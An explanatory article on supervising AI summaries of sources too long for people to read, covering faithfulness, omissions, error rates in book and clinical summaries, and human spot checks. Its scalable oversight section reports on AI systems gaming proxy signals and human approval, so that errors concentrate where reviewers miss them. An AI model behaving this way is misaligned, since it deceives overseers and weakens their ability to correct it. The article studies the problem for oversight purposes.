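# Supervising AI summaries of material too long for any human to review

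## What does it mean to supervise a summary of something nobody has read?

People increasingly use AI systems to summarize material they will not go through themselves, such as books, interview transcripts, hours of footage, large codebases and the logs of other AI systems. People usually judge a summary by comparing it with the original, but in these cases nobody has read the original or plans to. Supervising such a summary means finding grounds to accept, correct or reject it with a fraction of the effort of a full reading. Developers face the same difficulty when they train the AI system, because training often depends on human judgements of which summaries are good.

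### An example for the basic terms

Suppose engineers write a 300-page report on a town's road bridge, and a council officer has an AI system summarise it. The whole summary is: "Engineers inspected the bridge in May. It is safe for cars. Repairs will cost £2 million." The report is the *source*, the original material, which could also be footage, code or a log. A *segment* is a piece of the source short enough for a person to inspect, here a single page. The summary contains three *claims*, statements that someone can check against the source one at a time. The officer, who must judge the summary without reading the report, is the *reviewer*.

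Now suppose the inspection date on page 3 is 14 March. The claim about May is false, so the summary lacks *faithfulness*, which requires the source to support every claim in the summary. Suppose also that a careful reader of all 300 pages would come away with four important points: the bridge is safe for cars; lorries over 7.5 tonnes must stay off it until contractors replace the bearings; repairs will cost £2 million; and engineers must inspect it again within a year. The summary conveys two of the four, so its *coverage*, the share of the source's important content that it conveys, is one half. The lorry restriction and the repeat inspection are *omissions*, important content missing from the summary.

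If the officer changes "May" to "March", the summary becomes perfectly faithful, but its coverage is still one half, and a council that relied on it would let heavy lorries cross. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes more generally how a source can support everything in a summary that still omits a decision, qualification, quantity or condition on which the source's meaning depends.

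Checking coverage also requires judging which points are important, which checking faithfulness mostly doesn't. The inspection date has a right answer, but a haulage firm and a cycling club might list different points as the important ones in the report. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and "fuzzy" when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. By these definitions, checking a date is a crisp task, while deciding what a summary should include is a fuzzy one.

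### What full review would cost

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 240 words a minute, reading a 100,000-word book once takes about seven hours, not counting breaks, note-taking or going back to check anything.

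Judging a summary takes time on top of reading the source. For *FABLES*, a study of AI summaries of recent novels, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) could not feasibly pay people to read whole books just to assess summaries, so they hired people who had already read the books for pleasure. Each reader still needed about 11 hours, on average, to assess five summaries of one book, for a fee of $200.

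Code is slower to review. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months, ending in 2006. The company that sold the reviewing software analysed the data and advised reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because concentration fades. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, 500,000 lines of code take 1,250 hours to review. That is about 31 weeks at 40 hours a week, or more than 300 working days for someone who can manage four careful hours a day. The rate is old and only a rule of thumb, but even at twice that rate the review would take 625 hours.

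Some programmers have stopped trying to read the code that AI writes for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced. These two remarks are individual accounts, not measurements, though they come from people who build the systems.

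Unlike a book or a codebase, a public consultation consists of many separate responses. Anyone can read one in a minute, but there are too many to read them all. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss an AI mediator that drafts a statement of common ground from participants' written opinions. Researchers had tested it on groups of up to five, a size that human mediators can also handle. With 1,000 opinions, they write, it is already hard to tell whether the statement rests on opinions that nobody expressed. If each opinion were 100 words long, they would total 100,000 words and take seven hours to read, the same as the book.

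A novel or codebase can take as long to read as a set of consultation responses, but checking a summary of it is different. In a novel or codebase, the meaning of one segment can depend on another far away, so a reviewer who opens a single page may misread it. A consultation response can mostly be understood on its own. Proportion is hard to check there, because no single response can confirm or refute the claim that most residents favour a plan. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) works through a similar case, a collection of 60 news articles, half on business and half on science, where comparing the summary with every article by hand is impractical. Judging coverage depends partly on how the articles are spread across topics, and on whether the omitted ones form a substantial cluster or are isolated examples.

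### Why omissions are harder to rule out than false claims

The officer needs only page 3 to refute the claim that engineers inspected the bridge in May, but must know what is on all 300 pages to establish that the summary leaves out nothing important. A single passage can also prove an omission once somebody has found it. If the lorry restriction is on page 212, that page is enough, but nothing in the summary directs the officer to it. Karkehabadi and colleagues note that missing information leaves no stretch of output to inspect.

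The summary itself gives the reviewer a short, complete list of the claims to check. The summaries that Kim and colleagues studied averaged between 22 and 28 claims, depending on the model that wrote them, while the books ran to about 121,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). To list the omissions, a person or a program has to go through the source.

Automatic tests check faithfulness and coverage differently. To test faithfulness, *LongSumEval* (2026) turns the summary's claims into questions and compares the summary's answers with the source's. Its coverage test, unlike its faithfulness test, has to begin with the source. It draws questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary alone, marking a question "unanswerable" if the summary lacks the information.

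Some false claims are harder to refute than the one about May. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of unfaithful sentence. A sentence is *contradicting* if the source implies that it is false. It is *fabricated* if the source does not imply that it is false, and the source and outside knowledge together do not imply that it is true. The May claim contradicts the report. If the summary also said that residents support the repairs, and the report never mentioned residents, that claim would be fabricated and no page would refute it. To be certain it was fabricated, the officer would have to check every page for support, which is as laborious as looking for omissions. In practice, the officer can require a *source link*, a pointer from each claim to the passage that is supposed to support it, and treat a claim without one as unsupported. No similar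 requirement works for omissions, because there is no claim to attach a link to.

Even a claim that contradicts the source may take more than one passage to refute. Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims about novels by the reasoning that readers needed to reject them. Readers could reject 36.8% directly from the text. For example, one summary gave a character a brief affair with a man who is her husband in the book. For another 50.2%, readers had to reason indirectly from the narrative. One annotator remarked that for claims about writing style and intent, an accurate citation "would be the whole book". Ding and colleagues found that locating evidence was the most time-consuming part of judging faithfulness, even though their sources were far shorter than books, and they built a tool to highlight likely passages. The asymmetry is therefore strongest for specific facts such as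 dates, amounts and names, where the reviewer can tell from the claim what to look for, and it nearly disappears for sweeping claims about a long story.

### Three jobs of supervision

People check summaries for different purposes, and evidence that serves one purpose may be worth little for another.

Often the job is to accept or reject one summary. The council officer must decide about one bridge, and the AI system's being usually right offers little reassurance about that one case. But the officer knows which claims the decision rests on and can spend the available time checking them. If the stakes are high enough, the officer can still read the whole report.

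A council that summarises hundreds of reports a month also has to monitor how often its summarising system makes mistakes, and whether that changes after a software update or when a new type of report comes in. It can estimate this by checking a representative sample of the summaries, but the resulting error rate is of little help in identifying which particular summaries are wrong.

The remaining job is to produce a *training signal*, the information used during training to indicate which outputs are better. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the common method. People write example summaries or pick the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the summariser towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. One of the paper's training runs, on summaries of short passages,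 used 10,000 comparisons. If each comparison had required someone to read a new book, the reading alone would have taken 70,000 hours.

Training a model on reviewers' choices also changes the effect of their mistakes. Suppose reviewers reliably notice wrong dates and never notice missing conditions. If they only accept or reject single summaries, some bad ones get through. If their choices also train the model, wrong dates become rarer, while missing conditions go unpenalised and may even be rewarded, since a summary without caveats reads more smoothly. The reviewers then approve more summaries than before, and the remaining errors are mostly of the kind they miss. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that optimising AI systems that carry out safety research for human approval concentrates their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.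 This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the same reasoning applies to summaries. A catch rate measured before training may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch afterwards.

Switching to a signal that is easier to measure does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues give the accuracy of individual sentences as an example, and warn that optimising such substitutes can have unintended consequences. A summariser trained only on sentence accuracy could score perfectly by making only a few safe statements. Tessler and colleagues similarly worry that optimising group statements for endorsement by large groups may produce short, bland text of little substance.

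### Scalable oversight and the choice of books

AI safety researchers treat this as a case of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's objective would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and the robot can do well on these while doing the job badly. One of the paper's suggestions is to use the detailed inspection on a limited number of cases and an imperfect substitute on the rest.

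*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system learns to write fantasy novels, and the person who rewards it would have to read each novel to the end. The paper proposes an AI assistant that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and traces how the characters develop. But then the person depends on a summary of a novel they have not read, and somebody has to supervise that summary.

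In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise entire books as a test of supervision. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that judging such summaries directly would require a person to spend many hours reading the whole book. OpenAI described the project as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems act as people intend. Books are also a useful test because the obstacle is mainly time, not expertise. Researchers can check whether a shortcut worked by paying a few people to read the book and comparing their verdicts with those the shortcut produced, which isn't possible for many other tasks that are hard to supervise.

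Later definitions are broader. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, apply the term to systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Yet one of their two tests used a time limit to make the task difficult, giving participants five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of AI behaviour, and gives book summarisation as an example of complexity. For most summaries, reading time seems to be a bigger obstacle than complexity, since a literate adult can follow almost any page of a novel or a transcript. Bodkin and colleagues expect that in AI research, too, the volume of output will overwhelm human oversight long before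 the output is beyond expert understanding. They also report no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Several methods help a reviewer check more material in limited time. In a *spot check*, the reviewer picks a few claims or segments by judgement and compares them with the source. A *sampling audit* uses a random draw instead, which lets the reviewer estimate an error rate and state how uncertain the estimate is. An *automatic checker* is a program or model that scores whether the source supports each claim. An *LLM judge* is an automatic checker that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Tests for omissions start from the source and check whether the summary contains the facts or answers it should. In *staged summarisation*, a model summarises segments and then summarises those summaries until one remains,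 so a person can compare any single step with a short input. Other AI models can also help the reviewer, for instance by writing criticisms of a summary or debating its merits.

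## How often do AI summaries of long material go wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates for AI summaries range from under 2% to over 95%, largely because some researchers count wrong claims, some count wrong sentences, and others count summaries with at least one error. Researchers also disagree about what an error is, so it helps to separate the kinds of error before comparing the rates.

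### Kinds of error

The table continues the example of the bridge report, with some added details about the bearings and railings.

| Kind of error | In the report | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Nothing about residents' views | "Residents support the repairs." |
| Wrong entity or number | Repairs will cost £2 million | "Repairs will cost £3 million." |
| Wrong relation or cause | Road salt corroded the bearings | "Heavy lorries damaged the bearings." |
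| Wrong order of events | Engineers found corrosion, then closed a lane | "Engineers closed a lane, then found corrosion." |
| Overgeneralisation | Two of the six bearings have corroded | "The bearings have corroded." |
| Misplaced emphasis | One page of 300 on repainting the railings | A third of the text on the railings |
| Omission | Lorries over 7.5 tonnes must stay off | Nothing about lorries |

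Invented content, wrong numbers, wrong causes and overgeneralisations are failures of faithfulness, and omissions are failures of coverage. Errors of order and emphasis are harder to classify, because a summary can list true events in a misleading sequence, or dwell on a minor detail such as the railings, without making a false claim. Overgeneralisation also overlaps with omission, since it often happens when a model drops a qualifier such as "two of the six".

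### FABLES: readers who already knew the books

*FABLES* (Kim et al., 2024) was the first large-scale human evaluation of faithfulness in AI summaries of whole books. Developers have since replaced all five models in the study, so the rates it reports are out of date, but it shows in detail how book summaries fail.

The researchers recruited 14 readers who between them had read 26 books, nearly all novels. Most of the books were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned their plots during training. Each model summarised each book in stages, and GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims that made sense by themselves. For every claim, a reader chose one of four labels, gave a reason and, where possible, quoted the book, which they could search. Readers also commented freely on each summary as a whole, including what it left out.

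| Model | Claims faithful | Claims partly supported | Claims unfaithful | Claims readers could not verify | Summaries with omissions | Summaries with events out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
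| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

Every model made more partly supported claims than plainly unfaithful ones. Claude 3 Opus has an error rate of about 2% if only unfaithful claims count as errors, and about 9% if partly supported ones count too. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because they worked from segments of different lengths. Claude 3 Opus had segments of up to 180,000 tokens, enough to fit most of these books whole, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral had segments of about 2,000.

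Two of the books had a second reader, and the two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims. That is good agreement for judgements about fiction, but the remaining 9% is as large as Claude 3 Opus's whole shortfall, so this method could not precisely measure the error rate of a much better model.

Among the 205 unfaithful claims that the researchers classified, 38.6% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship and 31.5% got an event wrong. In one summary, a mother confronts the woman who stole her daughter's manuscript, but that confrontation never happens in the book. Another 11.2% got a cause wrong. In one summary, a man becomes a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous, when the actual reason was his abuse of a former girlfriend. High-level claims, such as those about a novel's structure, made up another 11.2%, and 7.5% were about characters' thoughts and feelings.

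Some invented claims came from text outside the story, such as acknowledgements and author biographies, which the researchers had left in. This text affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from each model except Claude 3 Opus. One reader complained that a summary was full of claims about the digital age, a theme absent from the book. The only basis was a mention of the author's social media accounts at the end.

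Depending on the model, between 33% and 65% of summaries lacked key events, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of theirs. These figures come from the free comments of readers who were not asked to list everything missing, so the true rates are probably higher. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, overemphasised the book's ending at the expense of the beginning in at least 20% of its summaries.

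Kim and colleagues also tested whether automatic checkers could replace the readers, using 723 claims about seven of the shorter books. Readers had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. The researchers scored the checkers by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims a checker catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Claude 3 Opus, given the entire book for each claim, scored 0.58 on unfaithful claims. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.25 with five passages from a keyword search. It scored only 0.26 with the quotations that the human readers had picked out, apparently because short quotations lacked the context it needed.

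### Why rates per claim, per sentence and per summary differ

In *FABLES*, 69% to 91% of claims were faithful, depending on the model, but only four of the 130 summaries (about 3%) consisted entirely of faithful claims. That count is from the paper's appendix; a footnote gives five.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. Suppose a summary contains 30 claims, each 98% likely to be right, and suppose the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 30 are right is

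0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

So a model that gets 2% of its claims wrong would make at least one error in 45% of summaries of this length. To produce error-free summaries 95% of the time, it would have to get 99.8% of its claims right.

Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two characters may get every later claim about them wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer summaries. If each summary makes 30 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of summaries containing an error can be anywhere from 2%, if every claim in a faulty summary is wrong, to 60%, if no summary has more than one error.

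Results from *FABLES* suggest some clustering of errors within summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries had about 23 claims each, and 71.5% of its claims were faithful. If errors had been independent, it would have produced a faultless summary roughly once in 2,400 attempts, but it produced two in 26. Claude 3 Opus would have produced two or three faultless summaries under the same assumption and produced none, though with only 24 summaries that could easily be bad luck. Evidently, the model with the highest share of faithful claims doesn't always produce the most faultless summaries.

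Rates per sentence are different again, because one sentence can hold several claims. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The study found hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the source, at a rate of 1.47%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of the summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits. The second figure is nearly 30 times the first, but most of the difference could come from the unit of counting. If a note had 30 sentences and errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one hallucination in about 36% of notes.

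A per-claim error rate can't include omissions. Researchers have to check the summary against a list of what the source contains, or count the summaries in which a reviewer noticed an omission. Kornblith used the second method and found that 47% of the GPT-4 summaries lacked clinically relevant information, while 33% had no errors of any kind.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The evidence on newer models is less direct than that in *FABLES*. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources included very long documents, sets of documents and texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. Human summaries scored between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness,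 while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Overall, the human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

Given these results, it is hard to argue that the models of early 2026 had solved summarisation. But the results don't measure how many claims were wrong, and it is unclear how well crowd workers can judge faithfulness when the source is very long. The researchers also ran four automatic checks of claims against outside knowledge, and human summaries again scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

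In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues posted a preprint evaluating Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, across a health system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main figures. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automatic checker that split the summaries into small factual units. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where its judgments matched physicians' on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, the checker flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

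That is about 60 units per summary, about seven of them flagged. If flags were independent across units, only about one summary in 2,000 would have none. The rate is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. If the checker disagreed with physicians on 3% of all units, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to nearly 15%, if every one was a missed error. Five summaries are also too few to assume that the checker works equally well on 671. Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, but doesn't say how many were pure invention and how many were smaller distortions.

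The tool also drew on a mean of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of the important information, but some could be lost before the model summarised anything. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool with a similar limit. The version at UC San Diego Health selected a subset of notes and could handle only 8,192 tokens, input and output combined. In both cases, a reviewer would be wrong to assume that a "summary of the record" used the whole record.

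When the researchers had the Epic IP Insights tool summarise the same material again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. The differences are not necessarily errors, since two good summaries can select different details. But a reviewer's approval of one summary is weak evidence that the next one will be acceptable, even for the same patient.

A trial at Stanford had more favourable results. *MedAgentBrief* describes a system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft discharge summaries from all the signed physician notes from a hospital stay. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received the drafts by email every morning (Stanford University, 2026). According to the medical information service epocrates, physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and judged that 88% had no potential for harm. Missing information was the most common problem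 (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while invented content was rare (2%).

The 2% and the 11.79% measure different things. At Stanford, doctors treating the patients reported the problems they noticed, whereas the checker in the other study went through every unit. The doctors knew their patients, which helps in spotting omissions, but they were also busy and may have let small errors pass. A single estimate based on both figures would be more precise than the evidence justifies. It seems safe to say only that a 2025 model given the full set of notes seldom invented anything its readers noticed, and left something out much more often.

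Physicians make mistakes in summaries too, so the relevant comparison is between AI summaries and theirs. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in drafts that began with AI than in those that physicians wrote, even though junior doctors had edited the AI drafts less.

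### Does a longer source mean more errors?

Summaries sometimes become more faithful as the source gets longer. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) gave models one document or section to summarise, then two, and so on. On scientific articles, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered beyond a certain length, perhaps because the models began to concentrate on the most recent material. On sets of news articles, faithfulness rose for most models as the researchers added more articles. These sources were only a few thousand words long, so the results provide little evidence about books.

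Position in the source had a clearer effect. The researchers matched each summary sentence to the document or section that best supported it and compared faithfulness scores by position. In four of the six datasets, summaries were most faithful to the beginning and end of the source and least faithful to the middle. The pattern also appeared in sets of documents with no natural order, which suggests that it isn't simply due to scientific articles having more technical middle sections.

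In a further experiment, the researchers moved the most relevant documents around and had GPT-4o summarise each arrangement. Position mattered most in sets of 100 documents, which totalled about 88,000 words, close to the length of a book. The average faithfulness score was 62.7 out of 100 with the most relevant documents at the start, 66.5 in the middle and 84.6 at the end. This fits with the overemphasis on endings that readers noticed in *FABLES*, although emphasis and faithfulness are different properties.

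All of these scores came from automatic checkers, which weakens the evidence. The main one, MiniCheck, reached a balanced accuracy of about 63% against human labels, where guessing would give 50%. It read each document separately, so a document's position could not have biased it directly, but differences of a few points deserve little weight. Results also varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, did best on the middle of the 100-document sets. A reviewer who can check only a few segments has some reason to include the middle of the source, but current models may not have the same weak spots as these models from 2024.

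### Summaries of many documents

A summary of many documents can misstate what they have in common, even if every point it makes appears in at least one of them. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models two to ten news articles or conversations of about 750 words each, and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. The dataset was built around known points, so the researchers could compare each bullet with the list of points it should have drawn on. They counted a bullet as hallucinated if it matched none of them. Hallucination rates averaged between 20% and 45% for news, and between 52% and 75% for conversations.

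Those figures sound worse than they are. The researchers inspected more than 700 bullets by hand and found that most of the errors were off-topic, redundant or too generic to be useful. Outright fabrication made up between 0% and 9% of the errors in news summaries, depending on the model and the task. A summary that restates the topic instead of giving a finding is poor, but it won't mislead anyone about the facts.

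In this experiment, increasing the number of documents from two to ten led mainly to more omissions. The hallucination rate changed by no more than five percentage points for most models, but the summaries conveyed a smaller share of the relevant points, partly because the models did not write enough extra bullets to cover the extra material. Accuracy also declined towards the end of the list, apart from some vague opening bullets, so a reviewer with little time has a reason not to check only the top.

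When the researchers asked only for points that more than one document shared, the models wrote shorter lists, but the hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the news summaries that the researchers inspected, at least 80% of the failures to follow instructions were points that the documents did not share. In a public consultation, the same error would present one resident's opinion as a common view.

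Belem and colleagues also asked the models about subtopics that none of the documents discussed. Although the models had instructions to reply that they had found nothing, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44%. A council that asks for a summary of residents' views on cycle lanes could therefore receive one even if no resident had mentioned cycle lanes.

### Overgeneralised science

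Some errors occur even when the source is short. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a result about some study participants becomes a statement about people in general. It might change a finding from past to present tense. Or it might turn a description into advice, such as by recommending a therapy when the source only described its benefits.

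Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these types. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. The odds of a broad conclusion were also nearly five times as high in AI summaries of full medical articles as in summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch* (95% confidence interval roughly three to eight times).

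Asking for accuracy often made the summaries worse. The count rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

The test is strict about wording. It counts changes of tense, which may mislead nobody, and Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary went beyond the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion. So 89 broad conclusions in 100 summaries does not mean that 89 summaries were misleading. Dropped quantities are more worrying. If a trial found that a drug helped 60% of participants and the summary reads "the drug helps patients", a reviewer who follows the source link will find a passage about the drug helping patients and may well approve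 the claim.

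## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

The most direct way to check a summary is to have a person compare some of its claims with the source. People can do this accurately, but the results depend heavily on how well they know the source and how much time they have.

### A spot check, step by step

Suppose the council officer has half an hour to check the summary of the bridge report.

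1. Choose a claim. The officer starts with "It is safe for cars", because the council's decision depends on it. If a sentence makes several claims, the officer checks each one separately.
2. Find the evidence. A search for "cars" leads only to a passage about parking. A search for "light vehicles" leads to page 211, where the engineers write that light vehicles may keep using the bridge.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim. It does, if cars count as light vehicles. The officer also reads the next page in case there are conditions, and comes across the restriction on lorries that the summary omits. An officer who stopped at the matching sentence would have missed it.
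4. Record the verdict and the page number. The officer needs at least four labels: supported, contradicted, no evidence found, and unclear. "No evidence found" does not mean "false", because the officer may have searched for the wrong words.

Finding the evidence is usually the slowest part of checking a claim. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) timed people checking summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, clause by clause. The median time per clause was 41 seconds overall, but 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary. The checkers sped up as they got to know the story. A reviewer who checks three or four claims and then moves on to another source doesn't get that benefit.

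The checkers judged 93% of the clauses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result, but the errors they had to find were clear-cut. The researchers had made them by changing names or negating statements in human-written summaries.

Krishna and colleagues also asked five of their annotators how they worked. All five used keyword searches, which helped more with names than with emotions or words that have synonyms. Almost all thought they needed to read the whole source, and one tried skimming before deciding it was easier to read everything first. They searched hardest before marking a clause as wrong, which a reviewer with a 300-page report has time to do for very few claims.

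### Do source links help?

Linking a summary to its source should help reviewers find the relevant passage faster. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested this with 20 people who answered questions about medical notes, each shown beside a GPT-4 summary. For half of the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained an error relevant to the question, participants answered correctly 12.5% of the time without links and 70% with them. They also answered faster with links. When experts had already corrected the summaries, participants answered correctly 75% of the time without links and 90% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

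The researchers designed the questions to be tricky, and each percentage for the faulty summaries comes from only about 40 answers. But a typical note was only 300 words and stayed on the screen throughout. Without links, people evidently trusted the summary even when they could have read the whole note in a little over a minute.

Krishna and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They gave some checkers automatic highlights of up to five relevant sentences, and gave others highlights that the researchers chose by hand. Accuracy was 92% in both groups and 93% without highlights. The automatic highlights didn't save time over a whole summary, but they cut the median time for the first five clauses from 116 seconds to 85. The hand-picked highlights cut it to 60. These early savings matter more to a reviewer with little time, because a spot check consists mostly of first clauses.

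The two studies are compatible if links help mainly by getting people to look at the source. Krishna's checkers were already doing that, because their job was to judge every clause. Kambhamettu's participants had a question to answer and could take the answer from the summary.

A link can lead to a real passage that doesn't support the claim. Doctors reviewed 159 links that GPT-4 had produced for Kambhamettu and colleagues and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Some of the faulty links covered only part of the claim, such as a link to one of the two sentences the reader needed. Another linked a sore throat and cough in the summary to "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that often but not always causes both. One summary reported new tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage described the patient's high blood pressure as stable and contained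 no request for tests. A reader will find this error by comparing the summary with the passage, but not by just checking that a link exists.

The links also came from a separate step after GPT-4 had written the summary, so they show where support for a claim might be, but not necessarily what the model based the claim on.

Checking every link is slow. The doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct one summary of about 150 words against its 300-word note, though reading both takes about two minutes.

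### Judging a whole summary at once

Reviewers often give a single verdict on a summary instead of judging its individual claims. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries, and in 37 of them the evaluators judged each summary as a whole. To compare the two methods, the researchers had three annotators rate each of 120 summaries as a whole and three judge the same summaries clause by clause. Judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles. Clause-by-clause scores therefore depend much less on who gives them, although annotators who agree can still all be wrong.

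One possible reason why overall verdicts go wrong is that people forgive a few errors in a mostly accurate summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared two rules for combining verdicts on single sentences. If each of a summary's *M* sentences gets a score *s* of 1 when it is faithful and 0 when it is not, the rules are:

minimum rule: min(s₁, s₂, …, s_M)

mean rule: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

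In the bridge summary, the sentence about the inspection date is false and the other two are true. The minimum rule gives 0, so the summary is unfaithful. The mean rule gives 0.67, so someone who accepts mostly correct summaries would approve this one. Researchers normally define faithfulness by the minimum rule.

The researchers tested which rule better matched the labels in four existing benchmarks, where each summary has a single "faithful" or "unfaithful" label. They had five LLM judges score every sentence, combined the scores by each rule and calculated how strongly the results correlated with the labels. If the judges made no mistakes and people applied the strict rule, the labels' correlation with the minimum would be 1 and their correlation with the mean would be lower, though the difference can be small. For three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being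 faithful, the correlation with the mean would still be 0.95.

The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, together with the results of a manual review.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Average number of sentences | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean correlated better | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
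| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

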